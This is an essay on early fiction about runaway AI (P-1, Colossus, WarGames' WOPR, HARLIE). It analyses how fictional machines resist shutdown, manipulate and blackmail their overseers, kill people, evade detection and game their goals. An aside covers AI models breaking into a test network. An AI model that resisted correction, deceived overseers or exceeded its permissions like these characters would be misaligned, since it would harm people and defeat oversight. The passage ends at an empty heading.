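# The Adolescence of P-1 and other early fiction about runaway AI

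## How P-1 spreads and slips from its maker's control

In *The Adolescence of P-1*, a 1977 science fiction novel by Thomas J. Ryan, a student writes a program to break into mainframe computers. The program spreads across North America, becomes self-aware and survives every attempt to delete it. The book is an early and unusually detailed story of runaway AI, meaning a machine intelligence that the people responsible for it can no longer direct or stop.

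Four other works of the period deal with the same problem. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a computer in charge of America's nuclear weapons uses them to rule its makers. The machine in David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) works to keep its owners from switching it off. In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), scientists give a computer a survival instinct and then attack it to find out whether they could still win. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager starts what he takes for a game with a military computer and comes close to setting off a nuclear war. These works and *The Adolescence of P-1* differ in what the machine wants, how it escapes human control and what people then do about it.

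### Mainframes and the supervisor

Ryan knew the machines he wrote about. According to Goodreads, he is a Canadian, born in 1942, who moved to the United States and worked as a computer troubleshooter. He was living in Garden Grove, California, when he wrote the novel. The computers in it are IBM System/360 mainframes, large and expensive machines that a university or company ran for many users at once. People fed them punched cards or typed at a terminal, and read the results on paper. SF Potpourri's *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* (2014) quotes a conversation in which one character puts the "brain" of such a machine at just under three megabytes. Telephone lines and microwave links joined many of these computers, so a job submitted in one city could run in another.

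The supervisor is the part of the operating system that controls all other programs and keeps them apart when they share a machine. It decides which program runs, how much storage each one gets and what each may access, so anyone who controls the supervisor controls the machine. Kirkus Reviews (1977) compared having access to the supervisor to having access to a bank vault, and Ryan's program to a passkey for every bank in town.

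Computers with minds of their own appeared in fiction well before P-1. In Murray Leinster's comic story "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), a networked home computer starts acting on its own initiative. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* lists Ryan's novel among stories of machine self-awareness, along with Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), in which the world's telephone network comes alive, and Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). Heinlein's machine, Mike, is the central computer of a lunar colony and helps lead the colonists' revolution against Earth (Franklin, 2000, *Computers in Fiction*). Clarke's network and Mike are equipment that was installed for ordinary purposes and turned out to have a mind, whereas P-1 starts as software whose whole purpose is to get into other people's equipment. Ryan spends a good part of the book on how it does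 so.

### What the matchboxes learn

In 1974 the student, Gregory Burgess, is drifting through liberal arts courses at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, when friends show him the university's IBM 360. He switches to computer science and becomes obsessed with taking over the machine. Donald Byrd explains his method in *Science Fiction's Intelligent Computers*, an article in the September 1981 issue of *BYTE*. The computer keeps a status word for the program it is running, and if Burgess can get that word set to zero, the hardware will treat his program as the supervisor. He nearly manages it several times, and the university throws him out.

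Then a friend tells him about an article in *Scientific American* on how to teach a set of matchboxes to play tic-tac-toe. The British researcher Donald Michie built a real matchbox machine from 304 boxes in 1961. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, called it a trial-and-error device, and by then he also had a version running on a Pegasus 2 computer. In the friend's simplified account, each possible move has a box with equal numbers of beads in two colours, one for yes and one for no. When that move is open, the player shakes the box, draws a bead, does what the colour dictates and notes the box and colour. After the game, the player removes one bead of the drawn colour from each box used if the game was lost, or adds one if it was won.

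Suppose a box starts with 4 white beads (make the move) and 4 red (don't), so the chance of drawing red is 4 in 8. The player draws red and the boxes lose, so one red bead is removed and the chance of red falls to 3 in 7, or about 43 percent. In the next game the player draws white and the boxes win, so a white bead is added. The box now has 5 white and 3 red, and the chance of red is 3 in 8, or 37.5 percent. The box contains no rules of tic-tac-toe and no information about why a move is bad. The method also assigns blame crudely, since a lost game removes a bead from every box that took part, including those whose moves were sound. Over enough games these errors mostly cancel out, because bad moves turn up in lost games more often than good ones do.

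Burgess applies the idea to breaking into computers. He fills almost four reels of magnetic tape with alternative subroutines, and his program swaps them in for any that are no longer useful, so a failed attack serves the same purpose as a lost game. He rents time on a 360 at a service bureau, a firm that sold computing by the hour, and the program cracks the supervisor. He then gets the bureau's computer to accept his program as the supervisor, has it send the program to other machines over the lines, and takes those over as well.

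### The instructions Burgess gives

His next program, The System, escapes his control. He builds it on the same principle but with a wider aim. It is meant to learn how to get past the supervisors of remote computers and acquire storage in them, then find the lines that lead from there to other machines. It has a secondary goal of avoiding detection. It should take only as much storage as the host computer can spare and, if necessary, "delete itself entirely in the interest of the host's operation".

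A final goal is one a machine pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with another goal. Storage is the final goal on this list, since Burgess wants the program to get it but has no use in mind for it. Cracking a supervisor and finding a telephone link are instrumental because they serve only to bring in more storage. Avoiding detection is harder to place. Burgess makes it a goal in its own right, but it would have been a sensible instrumental goal even if he hadn't, because an operator who finds the program will remove it.

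The System has four parts. One takes over the supervisor of a new machine. An acquisition routine then apparently runs in the supervisor's place. A routine analyzer can work out what any block of machine instructions does, and a routine generator can write the code for a function when the program needs one. Ryan calls what the generator adds "creativity". It is the boldest and vaguest invention in the book, and it matters because a program that can both read and write machine code can revise its own.

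### From 114 machines to 20,195

Burgess starts transmitting at 3:45 on 14 September 1974. The System soon has 114 computers, after two days according to Byrd and on its first day according to Kirkus Reviews. This is more than Burgess expected, so he sends a destruct routine after it. The routine fails, but the System also stops answering him. He assumes the experiment is over, although the program has become what Ryan calls "Alive".

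(Break-ins with nobody at the keyboard are no longer confined to novels: Britain's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with no way in planted for them, though the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds, there was no security team watching and a setup error gave a head start.)

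Burgess moves on, and The System keeps growing through 1975 and 1976. At one site with 48 megabytes, it takes 18 and nobody notices a slowdown. It keeps rewriting its own code to make it more efficient. By the time it controls about 7,700 computers, it has begun to keep a history file, a record of past decisions that it analyses to make better ones. The matchboxes kept no such record, only a bead more or a bead less after each game. SF Potpourri quotes the file's eventual size as 115 megabytes, spread over two dozen machines. The program learns from the telephone network's switching systems what it depends on, and it identifies power failures and people as threats to itself.

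By the time it contacts Burgess again, the program calls itself P-1, for "Privileged One", and holds 20,195 computers with 5,805 megabytes between them. That is an average of about 0.29 megabytes each, roughly a tenth of the storage in the three-megabyte machine that impresses Ryan's characters. Stealing so little from each owner helps P-1 stay free, because no owner has much reason to look for it, and an operator who found and erased a copy would remove only about one part in twenty thousand of the whole.

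### P-1 needs a human

By now P-1 wants things that it can't get over a telephone line. One is Pi Delta, a secret military computing complex in West Virginia, where three very large IBM machines sit in a secure building that can run for long periods without outside supplies. P-1 probes the complex through two computers that it already controls and that seem to have links to the place. The guards notice almost at once, and military investigators stay on P-1's trail for the rest of the book. P-1 also wants Crysto, a new kind of memory that works at very low temperatures, which a scientist named Wilfred Hundley is developing. Hundley won't take a job from a computer, so P-1 needs a human go-between, and its maker is the obvious choice.

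By this time Burgess is a programmer at American File Drawer, a firm that sells computing to businesses. One day late in 1976, the firm's mainframe stops working and types out the message CALL GREGORY, a scene that the PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011) singles out. Burgess assumes that someone is playing a joke from another site. He enters the old command that used to make his program report its size, and it returns the figures. P-1 now converses in fluent English. It has read Shakespeare, Faulkner and Conan Doyle, and it reads three newspapers every day through the computers that typeset them (Byrd thought this self-education wildly improbable).

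P-1 also tells Burgess its theory of how it came to have a mind. It thinks its urges to find more storage and avoid detection were close enough to hunger and fear to start a mind forming, which then developed fully once P-1 had enough storage.

Burgess is willing at first. With P-1's money, he and Linda, his girlfriend from Waterloo and by now his wife, set up a company to develop Crysto. They bring in Hundley to build a four-gigabyte unit, large enough to hold all of P-1. The unit would give P-1 speed and a permanent home, but moving to a single site would also make it easier to destroy, since nobody could have bombed all 20,195 computers it had been using.

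Meanwhile, Burke, an agent of the Navy's criminal investigation division, works out that the intruder at Pi Delta was a program, traces it to its author, Burgess, and threatens him with prison. To regain control, Burgess and Hundley go to Pi Delta and negotiate with P-1. They persuade it to serve as the complex's security monitor, which gives P-1 the building it wanted and the military, in theory, a very good guard. But P-1 keeps a personality profile of everyone it deals with, and it concludes from Burke's that he is a danger to it. It alters a flight controller's display so that he gives the wrong instructions, and Burke's plane flies into the ground.

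The military then decides that P-1 is unstable and sends in the Army. P-1 tries to transmit itself out over the microwave links, but the soldiers destroy the antennas. It has placed explosives around the building in case of an attack, and it sets some off to hold the soldiers back until it is persuaded to let them through so that fewer people will die. The soldiers reach the computer room and start laying their own charges, and Burgess dies trying to stop them. Distraught, P-1 detonates the remaining explosives, destroying the building and killing everyone in it.

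Some months later, Linda visits the computer lab at Waterloo and types "p 1" at a terminal. After she turns to go, the terminal prints OOLCAY ITAY, Pig Latin for "cool it".

### Why does it refuse to die?

Burgess wrote a program that was supposed to erase itself rather than inconvenience its host, but it ends up killing people to avoid being erased. The change comes very early, when the destruct routine fails, and "Alive" announces it more than explains it. P-1's talk of hunger and fear explains more, but it covers only the program's two goals and leaves out self-deletion, which was meant to limit them. Hunger would make P-1 take more storage, and fear would make it hide. In Burgess's design, though, self-deletion also helped the program hide, because no operator goes looking for a program that disappears before it slows the host down.

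The book contains parts of a better answer. One is the ambiguity of the word "itself". On a single computer, deleting the copy deletes the program, but when the program runs on 114 computers, one copy can erase itself to spare its host while the other 113 carry on, with little harm to the search for storage. Burgess's destruct routine was meant to end every copy at once, when no host was in trouble. His instructions had never provided for that, nor had they told the program to obey him. A program whose final goal is storage would lose all of it if every copy were deleted, so it has reason to resist even if it places no value on being alive. This is already a survival drive, a tendency to act to stay in existence, and it arose from another goal without anyone building it in.

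The learning method also discourages self-deletion. Each time a copy deletes itself, the program loses storage. The matchbox rule treats that as a lost game and removes a bead, making self-deletion less likely next time. Copies with a strong habit of deleting themselves would also disappear, leaving the ones that did so less often. The limit has plainly gone by late 1976, when P-1 halts a company's mainframe just to get one employee to the terminal.

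It is hard to tell how much of this Ryan intended. His title suggests instead that P-1 grows up, and SF Potpourri reads the book that way, as the story of a curious boy who becomes a murderous man. That suits a novel but explains little here, because P-1, unlike a child, started with orders to erase itself if it got in the way. A drive for storage alone doesn't explain the ending either. P-1 lets the soldiers in to save lives, and it blows up its own home because Burgess is dead. The explosion looks less reckless once the terminal at Waterloo starts printing, since some part of P-1 was evidently safe elsewhere. Even so, by the last chapters P-1 cares about at least one person, which nothing in the four parts of The System would lead a reader to expect.

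### Reception and *Hide and Seek*

Kirkus Reviews found the technical detail nearly impossible to follow at times but did not mind, because the character of P-1 was "outrageously fetching". It called Ryan a born storyteller with a weakness for arch effects. PaperBackSwap's *The Adolescence of P-1* reprints the publisher's extract from the *New York Times* review. The reviewer liked the idea of the computer as a child with awesome powers and a baby's emotions, and thought the novel scary and very much of its time. Later readers have mostly been charmed by the hardware. SF Potpourri, which was amused by the figures in megabytes, and The PorPor Books Blog both gave the novel four out of five.

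The Canadian broadcaster CBC adapted the book for television in 1984 as *Hide and Seek*, a 56-minute film. According to B&S About Movies' *Hide and Seek (1984)* (2021), the story moves to a Toronto high school, where Gregory is a teenage whiz whose friends call him "Hacker", and P-1 gets into the computer of a nuclear power plant, which it plans to use as a weapon against humanity. This P-1 is a much simpler villain than Ryan's. According to TMDB's *Hide and Seek (1984)*, the program hooks into the plant by accident. Viewers have called the film a copy of *WarGames*, released the year before. B&S About Movies defends it because Ryan's novel came first, but grants that the success of *WarGames* obviously prompted the CBC production. American public television later showed the film in its children's series *WonderWorks*. Baen Books reissued the novel in July 1985 with a back cover that, according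 to Author Wars' *The Adolescence of P-1*, advertised it as the source of a "1984 PBS-TV movie".

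## Colossus and WarGames, where computers control nuclear weapons

The makers of the computers in *Colossus* and *WarGames* give them control of nuclear weapons before anything goes wrong, so the machines don't have to work their way into a military computer centre as P-1 did. In both stories, the motive is roughly that the people in command trust a computer to do what is required in a crisis more than they trust each other.

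### Why nobody can switch Colossus off

D. F. Jones, a British naval commander in the Second World War, set his novel in the 1990s. Charles Forbin has designed a computer, housed inside the Rocky Mountains, that controls the nuclear arsenal of the United States of North America. The President tells the world that its defence is now "the responsibility of a machine". Kirkus Reviews quotes this announcement and the system's most important feature, which is that once it has started, "no human being can touch Colossus".

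Locking everyone out of Colossus serves a purpose, even if it sounds reckless. Nuclear deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that an attack would certainly bring retaliation. If a president could switch Colossus off, the enemy might hope that he would lose his nerve, or might get at somebody else with access. The makers also expect a calm, logical machine to be safer than a frightened human, and the President is glad to be rid of the burden. He dismisses Forbin's doubts about giving a machine absolute military power. But the lock keeps out the people who would need to correct a mistake just as well as it keeps out spies. In the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer is physically protected by its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat.

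### From a request to world rule

Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, and the Soviets admit to having one, called Guardian. Colossus asks for a direct link to it. According to Hachette's page for *Colossus*, the request worries Forbin because the computer he built shouldn't be able to ask for anything. He agrees anyway, because contact with the machine that would launch a Soviet attack seems to fit Colossus's mission of preventing one.

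The two computers start with mathematics and are soon exchanging scientific theories that no human knows, too fast for people on either side to follow. Both governments worry about their military secrets and cut the link. The computers demand that it be restored, and the leaders refuse. Colossus then fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will shoot down the missile heading for its own country until the link is working again. The leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

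From here on, people carry out the takeover themselves, because Colossus can only launch missiles and give orders. Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer, Kupri, on the machines' orders. The machines have both arsenals re-aimed at the rest of the world, and cameras and microphones monitor Forbin everywhere. Finally, Colossus announces that it controls the world and tells Forbin to build an even more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, whose residents will have to leave.

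### Colossus's argument and Forbin's answer

Colossus believes that it is doing what its makers asked. In a line from the film quoted by the magazine Strange Horizons, it says that its purpose is to prevent war and adds, "This objective is now attained." People can start wars as long as they control the weapons, and they can stop Colossus from preventing one as long as they can disobey or disconnect it. To prevent war for good, Colossus therefore has to control all the weapons and make everyone obey. Ruling the world is an instrumental goal that it worked out for itself from the final goal its makers gave it.

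This is an example of specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a request in a way the person asking did not intend. A ruler who fires a missile at a disobedient city is arguably punishing it rather than waging war, so Colossus can kill a great many people and still report success. Its makers wanted to prevent war so that people could stay alive and run their own affairs, but nobody put that purpose into the orders because it was too obvious. Colossus seems able to understand the purpose, since it debates the future of humanity with Forbin at length, but it doesn't accept that human self-government is worth the risk.

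In the film's version of the broadcast, Colossus offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death", as quoted in TCM's *The Forbin Project*. It then tells Forbin that freedom is an illusion and that people are better off under its rule than under one another's. In both versions it predicts that he will come to love it, and he replies, "Never!"

Forbin's refusal doesn't answer Colossus's argument. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the film's underlying message as the usual one, that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender our autonomy to machines. That position is hard to defend if the war would kill nearly everyone. Forbin could more easily argue that the peace Colossus offers is mostly protection from Colossus, since the computers fired the missiles in this story. He could also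 argue that if Colossus's plans for improving humanity turn out to be wrong, nobody will be able to correct them.

### The secret disarming, and "Never?"

Forbin has already tried to regain control by then. He and Kupri agreed that technicians should gradually disable the warheads during routine maintenance, until Colossus had no working ones left. Because the computer watches him constantly, Forbin pretends to be having an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, and passes messages to the others through her.

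The plan targets the source of Colossus's power, since Colossus could do very little without missiles. But Colossus therefore has every reason to watch its warheads closely, and the technicians must escape notice every time they touch one. If the chance of discovery were only 1 percent per missile, a plan to disarm 300 of them would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99 to the 300th power) of being completed undetected. Colossus does detect the sabotage, detonates the tampered warhead in its silo, and punishes the Americans by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

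The film makes the attempt look even more hopeless. Replacing the triggers is supposed to take three years, and Colossus knows about the work but lets it continue until it can make an example of two missile sites during its broadcast. Some programmers also try to overload the computer with a doctored test program, and it has them executed.

Forbin's "Never!" ends the film, but the novel has one more word, "Never?" The question mark suggests that he is no longer sure. It also leaves open whether Colossus would be proved right if people came to love it. Their love would prove little, because people who had never been free to choose another ruler would have nothing to compare Colossus with. Jones took up the question in two sequels. In the second book, according to Hachette's *The Fall of Colossus*, a Sect worships the computer as a god while a secret Fellowship tries to destroy it, and Forbin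 grows disillusioned. The last book, according to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, ends with Colossus as humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves, so Jones had evidently come to see some merit in its argument for ruling.

### How a teenager reaches WOPR

*WarGames* begins with a drill in which many of the officers in America's missile silos refuse to turn their launch keys. Engineers at NORAD, the North American command that watches for air and missile attacks, conclude that people are the weak point. They remove the officers and connect the missiles to WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), a computer that constantly simulates nuclear wars and learns from the results. COVE's *John Badham, Dir., War Games (1983)* points out that replacing the officers looked safer at the time.

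David Lightman, a high-school student in Seattle, wants to play a company's new games before they come out, so he has his computer dial every telephone number in Sunnyvale, California, and look for other computers. Fred Kaplan explains this technique, which hackers called demon-dialling, in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). The program lets each number ring twice and, if a modem answers, records the number so that the hacker can call back later. One of the machines David finds won't identify itself but offers a list of games, from chess and poker to "Global Thermonuclear War". Two friends tell him that programmers often leave themselves a secret password. David reads up on the machine's designer, Stephen Falken, and guesses that the password is the name of Falken's dead son, Joshua.

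The film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, wondered whether the plot was plausible, since they assumed the military would have closed its computers to public telephone lines. According to Kaplan, they asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had helped design software for the real NORAD computer. Ware told them not to worry. He said the computer was supposed to be closed, but some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open. Ware had been warning about the dangers of networked computers since 1967.

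### A game that WOPR intends to win

David chooses the Soviet side and targets American cities, and the screens at NORAD show a Soviet attack. He breaks the connection, but WOPR keeps playing because its goal is to win the game it has started. It replies "What's the difference?" when he later asks whether this is a game or real.

For WOPR, there is no difference between a simulated war and a real one. It learned about war entirely from simulations, in which missiles are entries in a record and a war ends when the program has worked out a winner. The engineers then connected the program to real missiles without changing its goal. When WOPR fills NORAD's screens with imaginary bombers and submarines, it is showing the state of the game, not lying. The officers can't tell from the screens whether the attack is real either. They find out by waiting to see whether bombs fall, and three bases that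 should have been destroyed report that they are unharmed. WOPR has no reason to check, because the answer would not affect the score.

The generals call off their retaliation, so WOPR tries to launch the missiles by itself. It doesn't have the launch codes and has to guess them. The screen shows it finding a ten-character code one character at a time, which is far easier than guessing the whole code at once. With 26 letters and 10 digits, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible codes, but if the system confirms each correct character separately, WOPR needs at most 360 guesses.

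Nobody can log in to stop WOPR or safely shut it down, because the system would treat its loss as a sign that an enemy had destroyed NORAD, and would launch all the missiles. P-1 and Colossus both have to defend themselves against people who want to stop them. WOPR doesn't defend itself and has no evident survival drive, but its engineers have protected it so well that it doesn't need one.

### Does WOPR learn anything about war?

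David has fetched Falken from the island where he was living under another name. Falken was convinced that nuclear war was inevitable and as futile as tic-tac-toe between two good players. They now tell the computer to play tic-tac-toe against itself. Michie's matchboxes learned the same game, but here the lesson is that skill doesn't help, because every game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. WOPR plays faster and faster, but every game is a draw. By then it has the launch codes, but before using them it runs through all its plans for nuclear war and finds that none of them has a winner. It calls war "a strange game" in which "the only winning move is not to play", gives up control of the missiles and suggests a game of chess.

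According to COVE, WOPR realises that the way to win is to prevent war. That is the film's message to the audience, and if WOPR has learned it too, it has acquired something like a value. The words "winning move" offer some support for this reading. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A perfectly played game of tic-tac-toe then scores 0 for each side, and so does not playing, so refusing to play can't be a *winning* move. Refusing beats a drawn nuclear war only if the player minds being destroyed even when the enemy is destroyed too. By that reasoning, WOPR must have begun to take deaths into account.

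I doubt that the film supports so much. WOPR searches for a war that somebody wins, fails to find one, and offers chess as the next game on the same list. If one of its plans had produced a winner, nothing it learned from tic-tac-toe would have kept it from using the launch codes. President Reagan had called for a defence against missiles in March 1983, less than three months before the film opened. An effective enough defence might have turned one of WOPR's draws into a win. What WOPR learned is true of the weapons it knew about, and it would have to learn the lesson again whenever the weapons changed.

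### Two ways of getting it wrong

In *The computer in science fiction*, the novelist Michael Kurland treats both films as long versions of one joke, in which the builders of the world's greatest computer ask it if there is a god and it answers, "There is now." The joke fits Colossus but not WOPR, which doesn't try to rule anyone.

Colossus understands its orders and knows what a missile does to a city, but it draws a conclusion that its makers reject. WOPR pursues its goal without grasping that anyone could die. Falken can stop WOPR by letting it discover that nobody can win, because its plan depends on the mistaken belief that somebody can. Forbin has no similar fact to show Colossus, which already knows that people want to be free and that its missiles kill them, and has allowed for both.

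Handing control of nuclear weapons to a computer is equally foolish in both stories. When *WarGames* begins, the officers who would not turn their keys look like a fault in the system, but when WOPR starts guessing the launch codes, there are no officers left to refuse a launch.

### What the film did in Washington

*WarGames* has a reputation for changing American policy. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls it one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing Washington. Kaplan gives the fullest account, drawing on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress, he put down his notes, described the plot, and asked General John Vessey,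 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a national security directive on protecting computers and telecommunications.

Official papers confirm the setting. The White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) records that the President and First Lady watched "War Games" at Camp David on 4 June, and that he met congressional leaders on Wednesday 8 June from 10:11 to 10:55. An attendance memo for that meeting, in the Reagan Library's *Presidential Briefing Papers* (1983), names seven senators and nine representatives, matching Kaplan's count of 16, and Vessey is listed as an expected participant. The planned subjects were an economic summit and the arms talks. None of these papers records what Reagan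 said about the film.

The evidence for that is what people remembered. *On June 3, 1983, "WarGames" premiered*, a forum post by mahatmakanejeeves (2023), traces the anecdote through two books. The journalist Lou Cannon's 1991 biography described Reagan retelling the plot, and Kaplan's 2016 book added Reagan's question to Vessey. A forum post is weak evidence for this history, but one later change is easy to see. In Kaplan's article, the quotation ends at "really happen?", and Kaplan explains in his own words that this meant breaking into sensitive computers. New America puts the explanation inside the quotation marks, as if Reagan had said it. But Reagan had just watched *WarGames*, and he might equally have been asking whether a computer could start a nuclear war.

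The directive also had other origins. A routing note with an early draft, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes the work as a rewrite of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group rewriting it first met on 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's meeting, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. According to the note, bringing in computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy. That change and the timing both fit the idea that Reagan's question started the work. But the news that summer also gave heavy coverage to the 414s, a group of young hackers who had got into a computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the note gives neither them nor the film as a reason.

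The best evidence connecting the film to NSDD-145 is Kaplan's report that Vessey gave Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former NSA analyst who later became the directive's main author. Latham could answer quickly because he knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that others could do the same to America. He was also an old friend of Willis Ware. So the film probably brought an existing worry to the President's attention, and may well have hastened the directive, but Latham and Ware already knew about the problem.

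The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), warns of foreign governments, terrorists and criminals but doesn't mention the film or teenagers. It made the director of the NSA responsible for securing government systems that handled sensitive information. Kaplan writes that it also put the agency in charge of business and personal computers, but the directive only tells the government to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private owners. Even so, Representative Jack Brooks of Texas objected to giving such a role to an agency barred from spying on Americans, and Congress passed his bill overriding the directive.

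NSDD-145 addresses the risk of someone dialing into a military computer, as the boy does in WarGames, but not the engineers' earlier decision to give that computer control of the missiles.

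## HARLIE, a computer that works to avoid being switched off

David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) is about how the computer HARLIE could get its way even though it has no missiles and its owners know exactly where it is and how to turn it off. Gerrold built the novel from stories that the magazine *Galaxy* had printed since 1969, and it was nominated for the Nebula and Hugo awards.

HARLIE stands for Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents. Novotny's blog review, *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (2019), describes HARLIE as the first computer that is aware of itself and writes its own programs. David Auberson, a research psychologist, runs the project with the engineer Don Handley. At first they want to know why HARLIE keeps breaking into strange poetry. The review explains that HARLIE is distorting its own senses, as a person might with drugs, because it hopes to understand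 human irrationality. HARLIE then asks Auberson what human beings are for, and he can't answer.

### A machine that has to pay its way

HARLIE costs the company a great deal and earns nothing, so Carl Elzer, the newest director, suggests shutting it down and selling the parts. He and the chairman, Dorne, tell Auberson to prove that HARLIE can make a profit, although they have already made up their minds. Auberson tells HARLIE that it needs to pay for itself.

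HARLIE responds by designing a larger machine, the G.O.D. (Graphic Omniscient Device), and having 180,000 feet of specifications printed, with detailed plans for building it. That is about 34 miles of paper, or nearly 200,000 sheets at 11 inches each. A director who read one sheet a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 400 working days to finish, so the board has to rely on someone else's account of what the machine will do.

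The G.O.D. would give HARLIE access to all knowledge and let it solve any problem people brought to it. It would also keep HARLIE from being switched off, because a company that had paid for the new machine would need HARLIE to use it. HARLIE's survival drive could be purely instrumental, since it was built to solve problems and couldn't solve any if Elzer sold its parts.

HARLIE has made other preparations. It has connected itself to computers outside the company and reprogrammed them. It has played matchmaker between Auberson and Annie Stimson, Dorne's executive secretary, and has been writing secretly to Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose work made HARLIE possible. Auberson finds out about all this before the board meets, apparently because HARLIE wants him to. He and Handley worry that the machine is out of control, but Auberson defends it anyway.

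At the meeting, Kroft turns out to be a major shareholder and bullies the directors into approving the G.O.D. Auberson learns only afterwards that the new machine will mainly be useful to HARLIE, which has been "pulling the strings all along", as Novotny puts it. He reflects that humanity may need a new game to play.

HARLIE is a runaway AI that can still be switched off. The directors lose control of it because they vote to keep it on, and each person who helps HARLIE has their own reason. In the revised edition, HARLIE also resorts to blackmail, which makes Auberson angry, according to G. M. Gauthier's *Book Review: When Harlie Was One*. But blackmail works on one person at a time, and it would have been little use against a board that expected no profit from the G.O.D.

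### Would switching it off be murder?

BookWyrm's *When Harlie was one* says that if HARLIE is conscious, disconnecting it would be murder. In the revised edition, Auberson insists that anything with a rational consciousness is a human being, whatever its body is made of. HARLIE writes poems, asks questions its makers can't answer and wants to go on existing, which would be enough evidence of consciousness in a person. The shutdown can't be defended on the grounds that a computer can be switched on again, because Elzer intends to break HARLIE up.

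Elzer argues mostly from cost. Gauthier complains that Gerrold made Elzer a straw man, even though Elzer's suspicion of HARLIE was more than warranted. Gauthier offers a philosophical objection to Auberson's claim that HARLIE is human. On Aristotle's view, a living being's form and its matter are a single thing, so a mind can't appear in a different kind of body and still be human. That may defeat Auberson's claim, but killing HARLIE could be wrong even if it isn't human, provided that it has a life of its own to lose.

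The quality of the evidence is a bigger difficulty. HARLIE has read almost everything people have written, so it could describe an inner life convincingly without having one, and it has an obvious interest in being believed. It has also arranged the love life of Auberson, the person judging whether it is conscious. But a conscious HARLIE would plead for its life too, so its pleading is weak evidence either way. The same problem has since come up with real AI. Terence Eden (2022) started reading the revised edition just as news came out that someone at Google had become convinced that the company's AI was sentient.

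Even if HARLIE is a person, it has no right to the G.O.D. The company could have kept HARLIE running without telephone lines or a larger machine, and accepted the loss. Auberson never gets to argue for that because the directors want a profit, so he defends HARLIE's life by asking them to give it much more power.

### Two child minds

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that researchers might program a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult's. Auberson has a similar job, guiding HARLIE from childhood to adulthood, and the two come to regard each other roughly as father and son. P-1 has no such upbringing and is already spread across thousands of computers when it finds Burgess.

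Critics noticed the similarity early. Constance M. Mellott wrote about these two novels in "Two Views of the Sentient Computer", an essay that Author Wars lists in the 1984 collection *Patterns of the Fantastic II*. Byrd pointed out that Isaac Asimov's "Escape!" (1945) had treated the same idea in less detail. In that story, a robot psychologist has to coax a computer with a child's personality through a problem that upsets it.

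Each machine's skills reflect how it developed. P-1 learned from computers and telephone exchanges, and it uses a flight controller's display to get rid of the investigator Burke. HARLIE developed through conversations with a psychologist, and when Elzer threatens it, it finds an ally who owns shares in the company.

HARLIE's methods are kinder than P-1's, but Auberson doesn't deserve much credit for that. According to Worlds Without End, HARLIE admits that it has ethics but no morals. When Auberson objects to the blackmail, he can't give HARLIE a reason, only a rule that one doesn't do such things. He has taught HARLIE a lot about people but hasn't persuaded it to let them make their own decisions. P-1, which nobody raised, at least lets Burgess talk it into a job at Pi Delta, while HARLIE is managing Auberson by the end of Gerrold's novel.

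### The VIRUS program

The novel is also part of the history of computer security because of a program named VIRUS. In the subplot, as Eugene Spafford summarises it in *The Internet Worm Incident*, an unethical scientist writes VIRUS, which dials telephone numbers at random until it reaches another computer, then breaks in and infects it. It slows each machine until the machine can do little except infect others. The scientist plans to sell a cure, VACCINE, but noise on a telephone line garbles VIRUS into a form that VACCINE can't stop.

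3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022) quotes at length a conversation in which a character tells Auberson that VIRUS erases itself from the first computer after moving to the second. Taken literally, that means it never infects more than one machine at a time, unlike a disease that spreads. Someone then suggests keeping the data banks off the telephone, but another character replies that the link has to work in both directions because anything else "just wouldn't be efficient enough". HARLIE benefits from the same reasoning, since a computer without outside connections would be safer but worth less to the company.

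Gerrold published a revised version, *Release 2.0*, in 1988. Stanton McCandlish says in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type* that the plot is much the same but the writing is tighter and the science better. HARLIE now stands for Human Analog Replication, Lethetic Intelligence Engine. In a preface to the 2014 reissue, Gerrold says he rewrote much of the dialogue and advises readers to avoid the original.

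The security passages that 3OHA quotes seem to come from the revised text. One describes WORMS, defined as VIRUS programs aimed at a particular target to steal, alter or erase information. Another lists numbered levels of defence, from checking incoming data at level three to testing all new software in simulation at level eleven. The lines about WORMS probably weren't in the 1972 book, because the word seems to have entered computing in 1975.

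### Who thought of it first?

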